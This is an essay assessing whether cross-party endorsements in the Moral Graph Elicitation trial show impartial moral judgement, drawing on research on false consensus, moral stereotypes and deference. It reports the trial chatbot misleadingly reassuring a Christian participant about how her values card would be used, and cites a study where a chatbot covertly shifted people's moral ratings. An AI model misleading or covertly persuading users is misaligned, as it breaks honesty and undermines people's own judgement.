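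Chen and colleagues could measure the effect because they recorded a first answer. But the trial's researchers didn't ask participants what they thought of the winning value before telling them that others had judged it wiser. So nobody can distinguish participants who changed their minds because of the group from those who saw the value's merits, or from those who would have ranked it above their own from the start.

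### Respect, learning and trust

In the rest of the survey, participants answered on a five-point scale, and Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. Of the participants, 89.1% agreed that the process represented them well, 70.3% that they had learned something about others' values, and 75.2% that they had gained respect for the other participants. The institute also reported that 71% found the process had clarified their own thinking.

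For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations with 300 Americans each on Pol.is, a platform where people submit statements and vote on other people's. One repeated an earlier Anthropic study that used public input to write rules for a chatbot. The other used the question about the Christian girl, with 25 opening replies from the trial as its first statements. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant. But the comparison is between whole experiences, and the trial's participants talked privately with an attentive chatbot, which many people would enjoy more than voting on a list.

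According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's survey of participants, Republicans were even more likely than Democrats to say that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Republicans also reported getting more clarity from the process and trusting it more to create a wise version of ChatGPT, while Democrats reported gaining more respect for other participants. If the chatbot had been nudging conservatives towards liberal values, some of them would probably have noticed and complained, but Republicans were the more satisfied group.

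Klingefjord and colleagues found something similar when they had a language model rate how ideological each person's first reply was. People who opened with slogans felt as well represented at the end as people who didn't.

These answers are good evidence that participants of both parties felt the researchers had treated them fairly, but not of how participants judged. Someone who had agreed with the winning value all along would feel well represented, and so would someone who put loyalty aside to recognise another person's insight.

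### Women who had considered an abortion

The researchers tried once to check the graph's wisdom against something other than votes. They reasoned that women who had had or considered an abortion would know something relevant about the first question. A language model searched the interviews and found 60 in which the participant mentioned such an experience. These produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of the interviews, or about 13.

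The researchers then tracked the rank of "Informed Autonomy" as the votes came in. It rose towards the top under PageRank, which counts indirect support, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the graph can identify expert values without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are.

This is a sensible test, because experience is a sign of wisdom that doesn't depend on the verdicts. But it tracks only one value, and 78% of the interviews with these women produced a different one. The participant whose card became "Religious Adherence" may well have been one of the 60, given her pregnancy scare in college. Her value is less common than "Informed Autonomy", but nothing in the researchers' definition of an expert makes it less expert.

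A value with that title is also roughly what supporters of abortion rights would hope to see ranked first. It may have risen because people of all kinds recognised what these women had learned, or because participants who already favoured autonomy endorsed stories that led to it. The researchers did not report the party of the people who voted for it, which would help readers tell which explanation is right.

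### Persuasive stories and larger runs

The researchers say they don't know how far GPT-4's stories swayed participants, and research on moral advice gives some reason to worry. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants decided whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced their answers even when it included no argument.

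Klingefjord and colleagues value transition stories because they let people vote with the moral reasoning in front of them. But if a bare recommendation can move people, a yes vote on a story is weak evidence that its reasoning persuaded them. They may have gone along with a narrator who sounded sure of having grown. The comparison with recommendations is imperfect, because a transition story isn't advice and the trial's participants were judging a character instead of deciding what to do.

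The reports on the trial also don't describe anyone asking participants again later. A follow-up would have been useful, because OpenAI notes that many of the teams it funded found public opinion changing frequently, even from day to day. A verdict given once, at the end of a 15-minute session, may change within a week.

In October 2023, the institute hoped to build a graph from 100 questions with participants from around the world, at an estimated cost of $50,000. The lead researcher, Oliver Klingefjord, told Prolific that the team was looking into a graph ten times the size of the first. By the time of the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues were training a model on a larger graph and expected to learn soon whether users preferred it. His funding proposal, *Wise AI*, described a four- to six-month project in which crowd workers would evaluate such a model. In his final report on that grant,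 he wrote that the money had come from other sources, and he gave no results.

A larger graph would reduce the noise in each arrow, and participants from other countries would widen the range of judges, but neither would show how the two parties voted. Somebody would have to break the votes down by party, which may already be possible with the data the institute released from the first trial.

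## Whether the value given up was the judge's own

Inferring that a judge is impartial from an endorsement assumes that the value given up was the judge's own. In the trial, the only evidence for this is the card from the interview, and people with the same card can say yes to the same story for very different reasons. Breaking the votes down by party would show who said yes, but not what each person gave up.

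### Four parents with the same card

Imagine four parents whose interviews about the homework question all ended with the card "Inspiring Discipline". All four read the astronomy story, in which the narrator gives up discipline for curiosity, and say that the narrator became wiser.

- Dana's card never fitted her. She told the chatbot that her son must do his homework before he plays because he had promised to, and GPT-4 took this for discipline. What she cares about is keeping promises.
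- Earl holds both values. He has always tried to spark his children's curiosity too, but the conversation turned to chores and he didn't mention it.
- Farah changes her mind as she reads. She realises that she wanted discipline so that her son could take pride in his work, and that evening she starts looking for something he would love to learn.
- George admires curiosity without adopting it. He thinks that his sister, who raises her children that way, is the wiser parent, but he still runs his own house by the timetable on the fridge.

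Only Farah moves away from a value of her own. George endorses curiosity over a value he holds, so the premise is true of him, but he still chooses as he did before. Dana never lived by discipline, so she gives up nothing.

Earl is harder to place. Discipline really is one of his values, but he didn't get curiosity from the story. By the trial's definition, curiosity is wiser only if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs discipline when the homework is late. If Earl still needs discipline in that situation, he should have said no. If he stopped needing it years ago, he made the transition then, and discipline was no longer his value when he took the survey.

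The moral graph records four identical votes.

### A card that its owner half accepted

There is a good case that most cards fit. Edelman and colleagues say the interviews filter out ideological slogans and reveal the criteria that guide people's decisions. Klingefjord and colleagues add that values are hard to fake in this format, because people learn what to attend to only by regularly living by a value. They also asked participants about their cards after the software had merged duplicates, and 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. If all 500 answered, that leaves about 25 people like Dana.

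But people can agree that a card represents them and still have important reservations. The Christian participant whose card became "Religious Adherence" did.

The pregnancy scare she recalled in her interview was part of a change in her own moral views. In college she was mostly concerned about herself, but she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what she pays attention to, she said she thinks of how others would feel, and that back then she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions. She added that the Bible has guidance for just about any circumstance.

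The card's four items are situations where religious beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles, actions that align with those beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. They leave out other people's feelings and the unborn child, whose pain and soul she had raised in her first message. She never mentioned loyalty or blessing, so those words came either from GPT-4 or, if the software matched her to an existing card, from someone else's interview.

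She first replied "Yes exactly" to the card, provided that the user was a Christian. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. She said no, because she couldn't encourage anybody to follow a false religion. The chatbot then asked her to think only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and submitted her value.

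The chatbot's reassurance was misleading because the researchers were collecting cards to build a shared target for a model that talks to everybody. Anyone who reads the card will conclude that its owner wants ChatGPT to help a Muslim live as a Muslim, which she had just refused to endorse.

The card also describes what ChatGPT should do rather than how she lives. She follows the Bible because she believes it is true, not on the principle that people should keep to whatever religion they have, and the premise requires a value that the judge chooses by. Klingefjord and colleagues concede part of this problem. They asked people which values they would use themselves in responding, and note that the best values for a language model may be different, for instance when it acts as a therapist.

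The winning value in her branch of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. The researchers describe it as less ideological than her card, and her card as less ideological than her opening message. They say participants widely endorsed the winning value but don't report her own vote on it, so she may or may not be among the 89% who supposedly endorsed a winning value ahead of their own.

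She could plausibly have answered either way. She might have welcomed a card about growing in faith, having just described how hers had matured, or she might have rejected its emphasis on personal conscience, since for her the Bible settles what to do. But even if she had said yes, we would have learned little about the premise. When she saw her own card, she insisted that other religions are false. That belief isn't on her card or in the researchers' description of the winning one, so she could have preferred the winning value without changing her mind about it.

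### Holding several values and naming one

Earl's case depends on a gap between what people value and what they mention. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) give a formal account of why a single answer can hide a person's other values. In their model, a person has several priorities, and each one ranks the options separately. Someone deciding whom a runaway trolley should spare may want to save as many people as possible and also to save their family. If 1,000 strangers are on one track and their mother is on the other, the two priorities conflict and the person may have no settled answer, but a survey that forces a choice will still record one.

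The trial did better than that when it collected verdicts, because participants could answer "not sure". But that answer covers people who feel strongly pulled both ways, people who don't care, and people who didn't follow the story. Flanigan and Si's model separates conflict from indifference. In their simulations, a learning system needs considerably fewer questions if people can report that they are undecided.

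Their model describes people who know all their priorities and can't reconcile them, whereas Earl forgot to mention one. There is a hint in the trial that such omissions are common. Participants ticked about 38% of other people's cards as wise for their question, or roughly two of the six they saw. People can tick a card without living by it, but the result suggests that many would recognise more values than the one their interview produced.

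The other hint is in the transcript. The Christian participant began with what Jesus would want and, as the chatbot kept asking questions, moved on to the commandment against killing, her fear in college, other people's feelings and the guidance of the Bible. If the chatbot had asked more about other people's feelings, she might well have left with a card about compassion. We can't tell from one transcript how often this happens, but a second interview on another day would be an easy way to find out.

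People may also name a value because their party expects them to. Elizabeth Chase Connors, a political scientist, described an experiment on this to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. She chose compromise as the value to test because people didn't already associate it with a party, and asked participants whether they valued it more than standing their ground. Those who first read that a group they would want to belong to endorsed compromise were more likely to endorse it than those who were only asked the question. The effect was larger among high self-monitors, who readily adapt how they present themselves to others.

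Connors also found that Democrats whose neighbours and colleagues are all Democrats are more likely to endorse equality than those whose neighbours and colleagues are politically mixed. She interprets this as social influence because people choose their neighbours and colleagues less freely than their friends, though they still have some choice about where they live and work.

In the same programme, the political scientist Robert Lupton defended the more traditional view that core values are durable. He said that surveys following the same people over time mostly show values shaping party loyalty more than the reverse, though he accepts that the influence runs both ways. Connors allows that some people have internalised their values too deeply for a social cue to move them. Their positions are therefore closer than their headline claims suggest, but neither lets us determine whether the person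 behind a given card holds values that deeply or would shift them in response to a social cue.

If a participant said he valued discipline only because people like him are supposed to, he lost nothing by endorsing curiosity in a private survey without party labels. The interview partly guards against this, because the chatbot asked about participants' own choices. Klingefjord and colleagues note that people can take up an ideology through peer pressure, or because they enjoy sharing a cause with others.

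In the pretests for Connors's experiment, the group people found most desirable was the one whose members listen to news sources that support both parties. If open-mindedness is that attractive, some participants may call another group's value wiser to make a good impression, just as others profess their own group's value for that reason.

### Can anyone judge against a value they still hold?

It is hard to find out whether a judge held the old value, A. A more basic difficulty is that calling B wiser, in the trial's sense, seems to require having already given up A.

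Read strictly, the definition means that people can find out whether B makes A unnecessary only by learning to choose by B. Once they have done so, they no longer need A, so it is no longer their value in that context. On this reading, nobody can know that B is wiser while still choosing by A, and George's verdict is at best a guess.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people become familiar with a value only by acting on it regularly, and that this makes values hard to fake. They also report that participants could evaluate moral reasoning without having lived through it. These views are hard to combine here, but both can be true if judging a value takes less experience than living by it. A learner driver can see her instructor change gear without thinking, and expect to do the same one day, long before she can. Similarly, George may foresee that he wouldn't miss the timetable if he ever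 got good at sparking curiosity. He stays with the timetable because he doubts he would get good at it, or because he is tired by seven in the evening.

His forecast still needs some basis, and Taylor, the philosopher behind the trial's idea of moral learning, describes what that could be. Taylor's 1992 essay *Explanation and Practical Reason* distinguishes two ways of arguing about morality. One tries to prove a position from facts or principles that nobody could reject. Taylor thinks this nearly always fails, and that its failure persuades people that moral argument is hopeless. The other starts from what the opponent already accepts and shows that, properly understood, it commits them to something they have been resisting. When this works, it changes their view by making them clearer about themselves.

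That describes Farah well. She learned that pride in one's work was what she had wanted from discipline all along. If Taylor is right, every reasoned change of mind draws on something the person already valued, so prior agreement of some kind doesn't discredit a judge. The difference between Farah and Earl is that Earl already looked for signs of curiosity when he made decisions about his children, while Farah shared only the deeper good that curiosity is supposed to serve.

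Taylor also explains how to show that such a change is a gain, using an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something moves it, and they struggled to say what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's successors could treat continued motion as needing no explanation, and they could also explain why the Aristotelians had got stuck. The move from Aristotle to Galileo makes sense as an advance in understanding, and nobody can tell an equally plausible story about the reverse move.

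The trial's main example doesn't obviously pass this test. In a reverse story, the narrator might have followed her curiosity from astronomy to pottery to Portuguese and never finished anything. Then she began practising the piano for half an hour every day, whether she felt like it or not, and found the sense of achievement she had been chasing. GPT-4 could write that story as easily as the original, and it concerns the same shared good of achievement and personal growth. If participants accepted both stories, neither yes would show a gain in wisdom. Including a reverse story would therefore help test whether the original describes a gain, as well as catch people who click yes to everything. On Taylor's account, the original describes a gain in large part because the reverse is implausible.

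Taylor also allows a change of view to be justified without an outside standard, when the change itself removes an error. The person who changed is usually best placed to describe it. The Christian participant did so when she said that in college she had thought mainly of herself and hadn't fully considered the outcome. Her transition is better grounded than any in GPT-4's stories because she really made it. A woman whose interview produced "Informed Autonomy" might report correcting an error on the way to the opposite conclusion. Someone would then have to compare the errors, which is harder than counting votes but closer to what Taylor means by reasoning.

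### Judges who know both values

John Stuart Mill held that the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both, whom he called the only competent judges. Applied to values, his rule favours Earl's vote, because Earl has lived by both discipline and curiosity. But the argument from endorsements has to discard that vote, since Earl already held the value he endorsed, and rely on people who know curiosity only from a card and a short story.

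Someone who lived by discipline alone for years and then by curiosity alone would meet Mill's requirement and count as having given something up. But they would have changed values before the survey, so their card would be about curiosity.

Taylor thinks that Mill's rule is muddled. A smoker can't help wanting to smoke, but nobody concludes that he ought to. Some wants stop mattering once we no longer have them, like Taylor's plan to eat a strawberry ice cream after lunch. Moral goals are different, because a person who stopped caring about them would show themselves to be insensitive or brutish. So it isn't enough that people who know both values prefer one of them. They must be able to say what the other value leaves out. This is a fair objection to counting preferences, but Mill's point about experience still holds, since people who have lived by both values are the most likely to know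 what each one leaves out.

The trial also relies on Ruth Chang's idea that a wiser value can balance others, which makes it less clear that a judge has to give anything up. Suppose Farah had moved to a value about matching the approach to the child, with routine for the dull tasks and freedom for the interesting ones. She would still prize discipline and use it on Tuesday evenings. She would no longer need discipline as a separate guide, in the trial's sense, but it would be odd to say she had judged against it.

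The researchers rely on balancing values to settle real conflicts between two values, which they say often works because both sides find the balancing value wiser than the one they picked. This may be an excellent way to reach agreement because each side keeps what it cared about, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of impartiality.

### Taking someone else's word for it

George may be trusting his sister, who has been right about children for 20 years, rather than forecasting. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means believing a moral claim because somebody else holds it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. It offers another solution to the puzzle, since George can have grounds for calling his sister's value wiser without having learned to choose by it.

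Philosophers disagree about whether he should. David Enoch defends deference because moral mistakes hurt other people. If a friend is more reliable than you about whether an act would wrong someone, ignoring your friend exposes that person to a needless risk. Sarah McGrath finds deference puzzling because we routinely rely on experts about facts, yet feel that something has gone wrong when a person does the same with a purely moral question. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give the example of someone who thinks eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. Alison Hills attributes the problem to a lack of moral understanding. Other critics call deference inauthentic or a failure of virtue.

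Enoch and Hills can both be right about George. It may be reasonable for him to trust his sister, particularly if his son would benefit. But he can't say what curiosity clarifies about discipline, and if his son lost interest in everything at 14, he would have to phone her again. Recognising a wise person is an achievement, but the argument from endorsements requires him to recognise what is wise about her value, and he hasn't done that.

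Participants in the trial had a fictional narrator and a story by GPT-4 rather than a wise sister to consult, so it matters how people respond to moral persuasion from a machine. Landes and colleagues ran three studies in the UK to find out whether people follow such advice because of the reasons it gives or defer to it.

In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. Participants read four sentences of advice, all written by GPT-4o, which they believed came either from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a PhD. They then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable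 than ChatGPT, but advice attributed to the philosopher wasn't detectably more persuasive.

In the second study, 490 participants answered a dilemma, put questions to a chatbot, received its advice on the dilemma, and then answered again. The researchers had set up the chatbot to respond to the questions either helpfully or uselessly. The useless version told one person to deal with idle teammates through daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated it badly, but when it later gave them ordinary advice on the dilemma, they shifted their answers about as much as people who had talked to the helpful version.

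This could mean that people ignore the adviser and weigh the reasons. The third study, with 663 people, tested that by varying the reasons for the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons, another read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons involving sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. People who read the bare recommendation moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and the sensible reasons didn't produce a significantly larger shift. The absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way.

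Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice as long as it seems good enough. If so, people were likely to defer to the trial's stories, because the researchers had designed the prompts to make each transition plausible.

The third study doesn't quite prove deference, though. The restated dilemma reminded people that the laptop could sell for $300 instead of $200, which is the main reason to sell it online, so they may have been responding to a reason they could see for themselves. Sensible reasons may also have helped a little. Going by the combined averages, that group moved about 10 points, and the study can't rule out a real difference of that size. Reasons for adopting an unfamiliar value are less obvious than reasons for wanting another $100, so a good story could matter more in the trial than good reasons did here.

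The study's survey answers are more worrying for anyone who hopes to tell Farah from George by asking them. People who read sensible reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, although their answers hadn't moved significantly further. On the whole, participants reported that the advice hadn't affected them. A better test would give half the participants the full astronomy transition story and the other half a version without the reasons, which says only that the narrator used to choose by discipline, now chooses by curiosity and feels wiser. If both versions got the same share of yes votes, the reasoning in the story wouldn't be what persuades people.

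### Changing one's mind for good

Farah's change of mind would mean little if it did not last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that such changes can last, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For four of the acts, each participant then talked with a chatbot that was secretly trying to shift their rating, and for four others, with a chatbot that talked about something else.

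The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the ratings it had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. The smaller set of ratings it had tried to raise, from 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four acts barely changed.

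Part of this might be regression to the mean, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot always pushed them in that direction. The average for the comparison acts can't rule this out, since high and low ratings among them would drift in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses excluded this explanation. However, they measured verdicts on particular acts, and someone can judge a manager less harshly without changing any of the values that guide their choices.

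If the effect is real, it makes Farah both more and less useful as evidence. She can sincerely give up discipline after a short encounter with a machine and still choose by curiosity two weeks later, so nobody can dismiss her yes as politeness. But the persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient depending on which way it pushed, and participants found it no more convincing than the one that wasn't trying to persuade them. If the software had shown Farah the story about the piano instead, she might have finished the survey more attached to discipline than when she began.

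## False consensus, and values the two sides already share

The argument from endorsements also works only if the endorsed value is new to the judge, as curiosity was to Farah but not to Earl. The trial's researchers didn't ask participants beforehand which values they already held. The results seem impressive because we assume that people with different cards, or from different parties, hold different values.

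Psychologists have found two errors in how people judge such differences, and the errors seem to contradict each other. People overestimate how many others would choose as they do, and they overestimate how far their political opponents' values are from their own. The first error raises the question of how common most people's values really are. The second makes agreement between opponents look more surprising than it is.

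### Who else would wear the sign?

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), by Ross, Greene and House, reports a study in which Stanford researchers asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. Half the boards read "Eat at Joe's" and the other half "Repent". Students who refused still got their course credit. After choosing, each student estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

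| Sign | Students who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Repent | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 62% | 33% |

Students thought most others would make the same choice they did, whichever it was. Ross and colleagues named this the false consensus effect, the tendency to see one's own choices and judgements as relatively common and appropriate, and the alternatives as uncommon, deviant or inappropriate.

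The false consensus effect is relative, so people can show it without overestimating how many others would choose as they did. A man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he finds it less odd than the rest of us do. The students who agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" sign underestimated how many others would agree, but they still showed the effect because they guessed higher than the students who refused.

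Ross and colleagues also asked another 80 students to describe themselves on 34 points and to estimate how many college students were like them. On 32 of the 34, people who put themselves in a category thought it more common than other people did, although many of the differences were small. Supporters of the Women's Liberation Movement guessed that 57% of students supported it, and everyone else guessed 33%. But students who were left of centre guessed that 60% of students were on the left, and students who weren't guessed 58%.

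### Why one's own choice is evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought much of this was good reasoning. Individual cases correlate with overall frequencies, so a single case is some evidence about the frequency. Dawes (1999) complained that psychologists call this inference a false consensus effect when the single case is oneself.

*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) sets out the mathematics. An urn holds 100 chips, each blue or red, and every possible mixture is equally likely. Before any chip is drawn, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is 50%. If the first chip is blue, the mostly blue mixtures become more likely, because they yield a blue chip more often, and the best estimate rises to 67%. In general, if k of n chips drawn are blue, the best estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

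A student's own decision about the sandwich board is in effect a random sample of one from all students. If she knows nothing else, she should estimate that 67% of students would agree to wear it if she agrees herself, and that 33% would agree if she refuses. The average estimates in the study were 62% and 33%, so the best-known evidence of false consensus is almost what a perfect reasoner with no other information would produce.

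However, students know something about other students, and the more they know, the less their own choice should change their estimate. Some gaps are also too wide for even complete ignorance to justify. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, 42% of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers guessed that 69% had, and non-buyers guessed 29%. That gap is 40 points, while the urn would justify only 33.

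Krueger and Clement looked for the part of the effect that good reasoning can't explain. They asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of adults would agree. They then compared the estimates with the actual percentages. Students' estimates tended to err higher for statements they agreed with than for those they didn't, with an average correlation of 0.16. This wouldn't happen if students relied on their own answers only as far as those answers were informative. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the right percentage after every estimate reduced it.

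In another of their experiments, students read about the sandwich-board study and then imagined meeting 20 of its participants by chance, all of whom had agreed to wear the sign. The urn formula then gives about 95% as the best estimate of the overall share who agreed, and one's own choice should shift that estimate by less than 5 points. Students who would have worn the sign guessed 67%, and those who would have refused guessed 52%. Both groups gave too little weight to the 20 strangers, and their guesses still differed by 15 points.

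Economists have had more success in removing the bias. Engelmann and Strobel (2000), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, paid people for accurate estimates and told them what some of the others had chosen. The effect vanished, and on the whole people gave their own choices too little weight. In Engelmann and Strobel (2004), *The False Consensus Effect*, it came back when getting the information took a little effort. People seem to rely on their own choices mainly because that information is the easiest to get.

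So the irrational part of false consensus is fairly small, and it concerns how many people share a view, not whether the view is wise. The rational part weakens the argument from endorsements more. One's own answer is evidence about other people only because most people hold the majority view on most things. Krueger and Clement confirmed this for their students, whose answers tended to match the public's. Without that match, the students' estimates would have had almost no accuracy.

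If most of the values people hold are common ones, the value on a stranger's card is probably one the judge already has. Suppose that 80% of people hold each of ten common values, that 20% hold each of ten rare ones, and that an interview brings out one of a person's values at random. The average person then holds eight common values and two rare ones, so four cards in five describe a common value. The chance that a randomly chosen judge already holds the value on a randomly chosen card is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The figure is the same for a card from the other party if both parties hold the common values equally often.

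### Opponents who seem further away than they are

Most Americans would probably guess a much lower figure for a card from the other party. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, measured how wrong such guesses are. Their 2,212 participants, all American visitors to a psychology website, filled in a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern, sometimes for themselves and sometimes as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. In one half, people rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong. In the other half, they rate how far they agree with statements, such as that being a team player is more important than expressing oneself.

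The table shows the difference between the average liberal and conservative ratings on the six-point scales, calculated from the averages in the paper. The real gap uses ratings people gave for themselves, and the imagined gap uses ratings people gave as if they were typical liberals or conservatives.

| Concern | Relevance: real gap | Relevance: imagined gap | Statements: real gap | Statements: imagined gap |
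|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.57 | 1.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 1.15 |
| Authority | 0.44 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 2.03 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.41 | 2.12 |

Participants correctly believed that liberals care more about harm and fairness, and that conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity. But each imagined gap is at least 1.5 times as large as the real one, and most of the imagined gaps for relevance are more than twice as large.

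The most striking mistake was about harm. When answering for themselves, conservatives rated harm the most relevant of the five concerns, with an average of 3.43, and even those who called themselves strongly conservative gave it 3.23. Participants answering as a typical conservative gave it 2.46 and rated only fairness lower. Liberals made the largest errors, but moderates and conservatives also underestimated how much conservatives care about harm.

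Website visitors aren't a random sample of Americans, and this group had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives. Graham and colleagues therefore also compared the guesses with a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people. They conclude that people across the political spectrum exaggerate the differences between the two sides.

### Making both mistakes at once

People can believe both that others are like themselves and that their opponents are very unlike them, because the two beliefs are about different groups. Krueger and Clement mention an earlier experiment in which people gave too much weight to their own answers when estimating the views of the general public or of their own gender, but not when estimating the views of the other gender. If the same holds for parties, people project their views onto everyone except those they think of as the other side.

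Suppose 70% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats value curiosity in children. A Republican father who values it guesses that 90% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats do. If the parties are the same size, his guess for the two combined is 75%, which is too high. He also believes the parties are 30 points apart, when they don't differ.

The first error may help cause the second. Ross and colleagues asked the students in the sandwich-board study to judge the personality of one person who had worn the sign and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the wearer than about the fellow refuser, while students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. To someone who thinks nearly everyone would refuse, an unusual character is the obvious explanation for a person who agreed. In politics, people may likewise conclude that the other side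 has an unusual morality. Graham and colleagues also cite research on naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is, as a reason to expect partisans to exaggerate.

The second error affects people who read about the trial as well as those who took part. The Meaning Alignment Institute says many people are surprised that it got a clear moral graph at all. If harm was already the concern that conservatives rated highest, we should expect a Republican to endorse a value about protecting a frightened girl. A reader who thinks conservatives care little about harm will be impressed by the endorsement, but that surprise would then come from a mistaken picture of Republicans and wouldn't be evidence that this one looked beyond his own side's values.

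### Reading one's own value into a card

A judge can also make a new value familiar by misreading it. For example, Helen's own card is "Inspiring Discipline". She reads the card "Igniting Curiosity", which describes moments when someone's eyes light up and chances to guide people towards their passions, and she thinks of her daughter at swimming practice. The girl's eyes light up when she beats her own time, and Helen guides her towards that passion by getting her out of bed at five in the morning. When Helen says yes to the story, she is endorsing the value she already held, under a title from somebody else's interview.

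Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, found signs of such misreadings on a large scale. They asked 1,079 Americans to read 30 posts each from X and rate how strongly each post expressed 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. Although the raters were first trained and had to pass a short test, two people who read the same post usually gave quite different answers, with an average rank correlation of only 0.2. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for all people in it, and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

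For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may be projecting their own values onto what they read. The eight include achievement and independent thought, which are close to the discipline and curiosity that GPT-4 named as shared by the two sides. A parent who prizes achievement may therefore be more likely than others to see it in the story about astronomy.

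The other 11 values showed no such link. They included humility and caring, the two that raters disagreed about most, so projection can't explain most of the disagreement. Epstein and colleagues also warn that their correlation understates agreement, because most posts express few of the values and small differences in ratings can change the order a lot.

A values card should leave less room for projection than a post does, because its purpose is to state a value. But readers still have to supply the examples, as Helen did. According to *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990), people overestimate agreement with themselves most on the items that leave the most room for interpretation. The trial's cards seem to have suited a question about abortion as well as one about homework, which would leave a lot of room for interpretation.

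Experimenters could check for this with one question. Before the verdict, they could ask each judge what a parent who lives by the card would do on a school night when the homework isn't finished, and ask the same of the person whose interview produced the card. If Helen says the parent would set a timer and the interviewee says the parent would ask the boy what he has been reading about, Helen is judging a different value from the one the interviewee described.

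### If the conflict was an illusion

The trial's researchers give the strongest reason to think that judges already held the values they endorsed. In its first report, the Meaning Alignment Institute says the common belief that humans disagree about values is "at least partly" an illusion. In its view, people disagree instead about ideological commitments, meaning the rules and slogans that protect their values. The World Values Survey, for instance, asks 60,000 people around the world whether they agree that "we depend too much on science and not enough on faith", but not what faith or science makes possible in their lives. The institute expects answers to the second question would overlap much more.

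The chatbot worked on the same theory. If a participant said that ChatGPT should send the Christian girl to a local religious leader, the chatbot might find that he wanted her to have wise mentors. It might trace the slogan "Her body, her choice" to the thought that people have to live with the decisions they have made. The institute says that the chatbot usually arrives at a more universal value that many would agree with. It admits that some rules aren't based on a deeper value, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person.

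The figures from Graham and colleagues partly support the theory. Half of their questionnaire asks people to rate how relevant different considerations are, which is close to what values cards record, since the cards list what people attend to. The other half asks them to rate statements, which are more like slogans. On loyalty, authority and purity, liberals and conservatives were much closer together on relevance than on statements. For authority, the gap was 0.44 on relevance and 1.19 on statements. On harm and fairness, the gap was almost the same in both halves. The halves use different items, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some, but not all, of the conflict disappears when people talk about considerations.

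The theory helps the moral graph but weakens the argument from endorsements. If the value behind a Democrat's slogan is that people must live with their decisions, a Republican can endorse it without changing his mind. He may have believed it all his life, and may even think it a reason against abortion. His endorsement then shows that the two share a value, but it is little evidence that he could judge against one of his own values.

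Suppose 100 Republicans with card A read a story that ends in value B, which came from a Democrat's interview. Suppose also that 90% of those who already hold B say yes, and 25% of those to whom B is new do.

| Republicans who already hold B | Yes votes from them | Yes votes from those to whom B is new | Total yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| 80 of 100 | 72 | 5 | 77 |

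The more values the two sides share, the more cross-party agreement there will be in the trial, and the fewer yes votes will come from people like Farah. Agreement is twice as high in the second row as in the first, but only a quarter as many endorsements could be evidence of impartial judgement. The institute can explain high agreement by saying that the conflict was an illusion, or by saying that people put aside their affiliations to focus on what was best, but the more agreement the first explanation accounts for, the less is left for the second to explain.

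This matters less for the institute's practical aim, because developers who want a chatbot that both parties trust can use shared values whether or not anyone was impartial.

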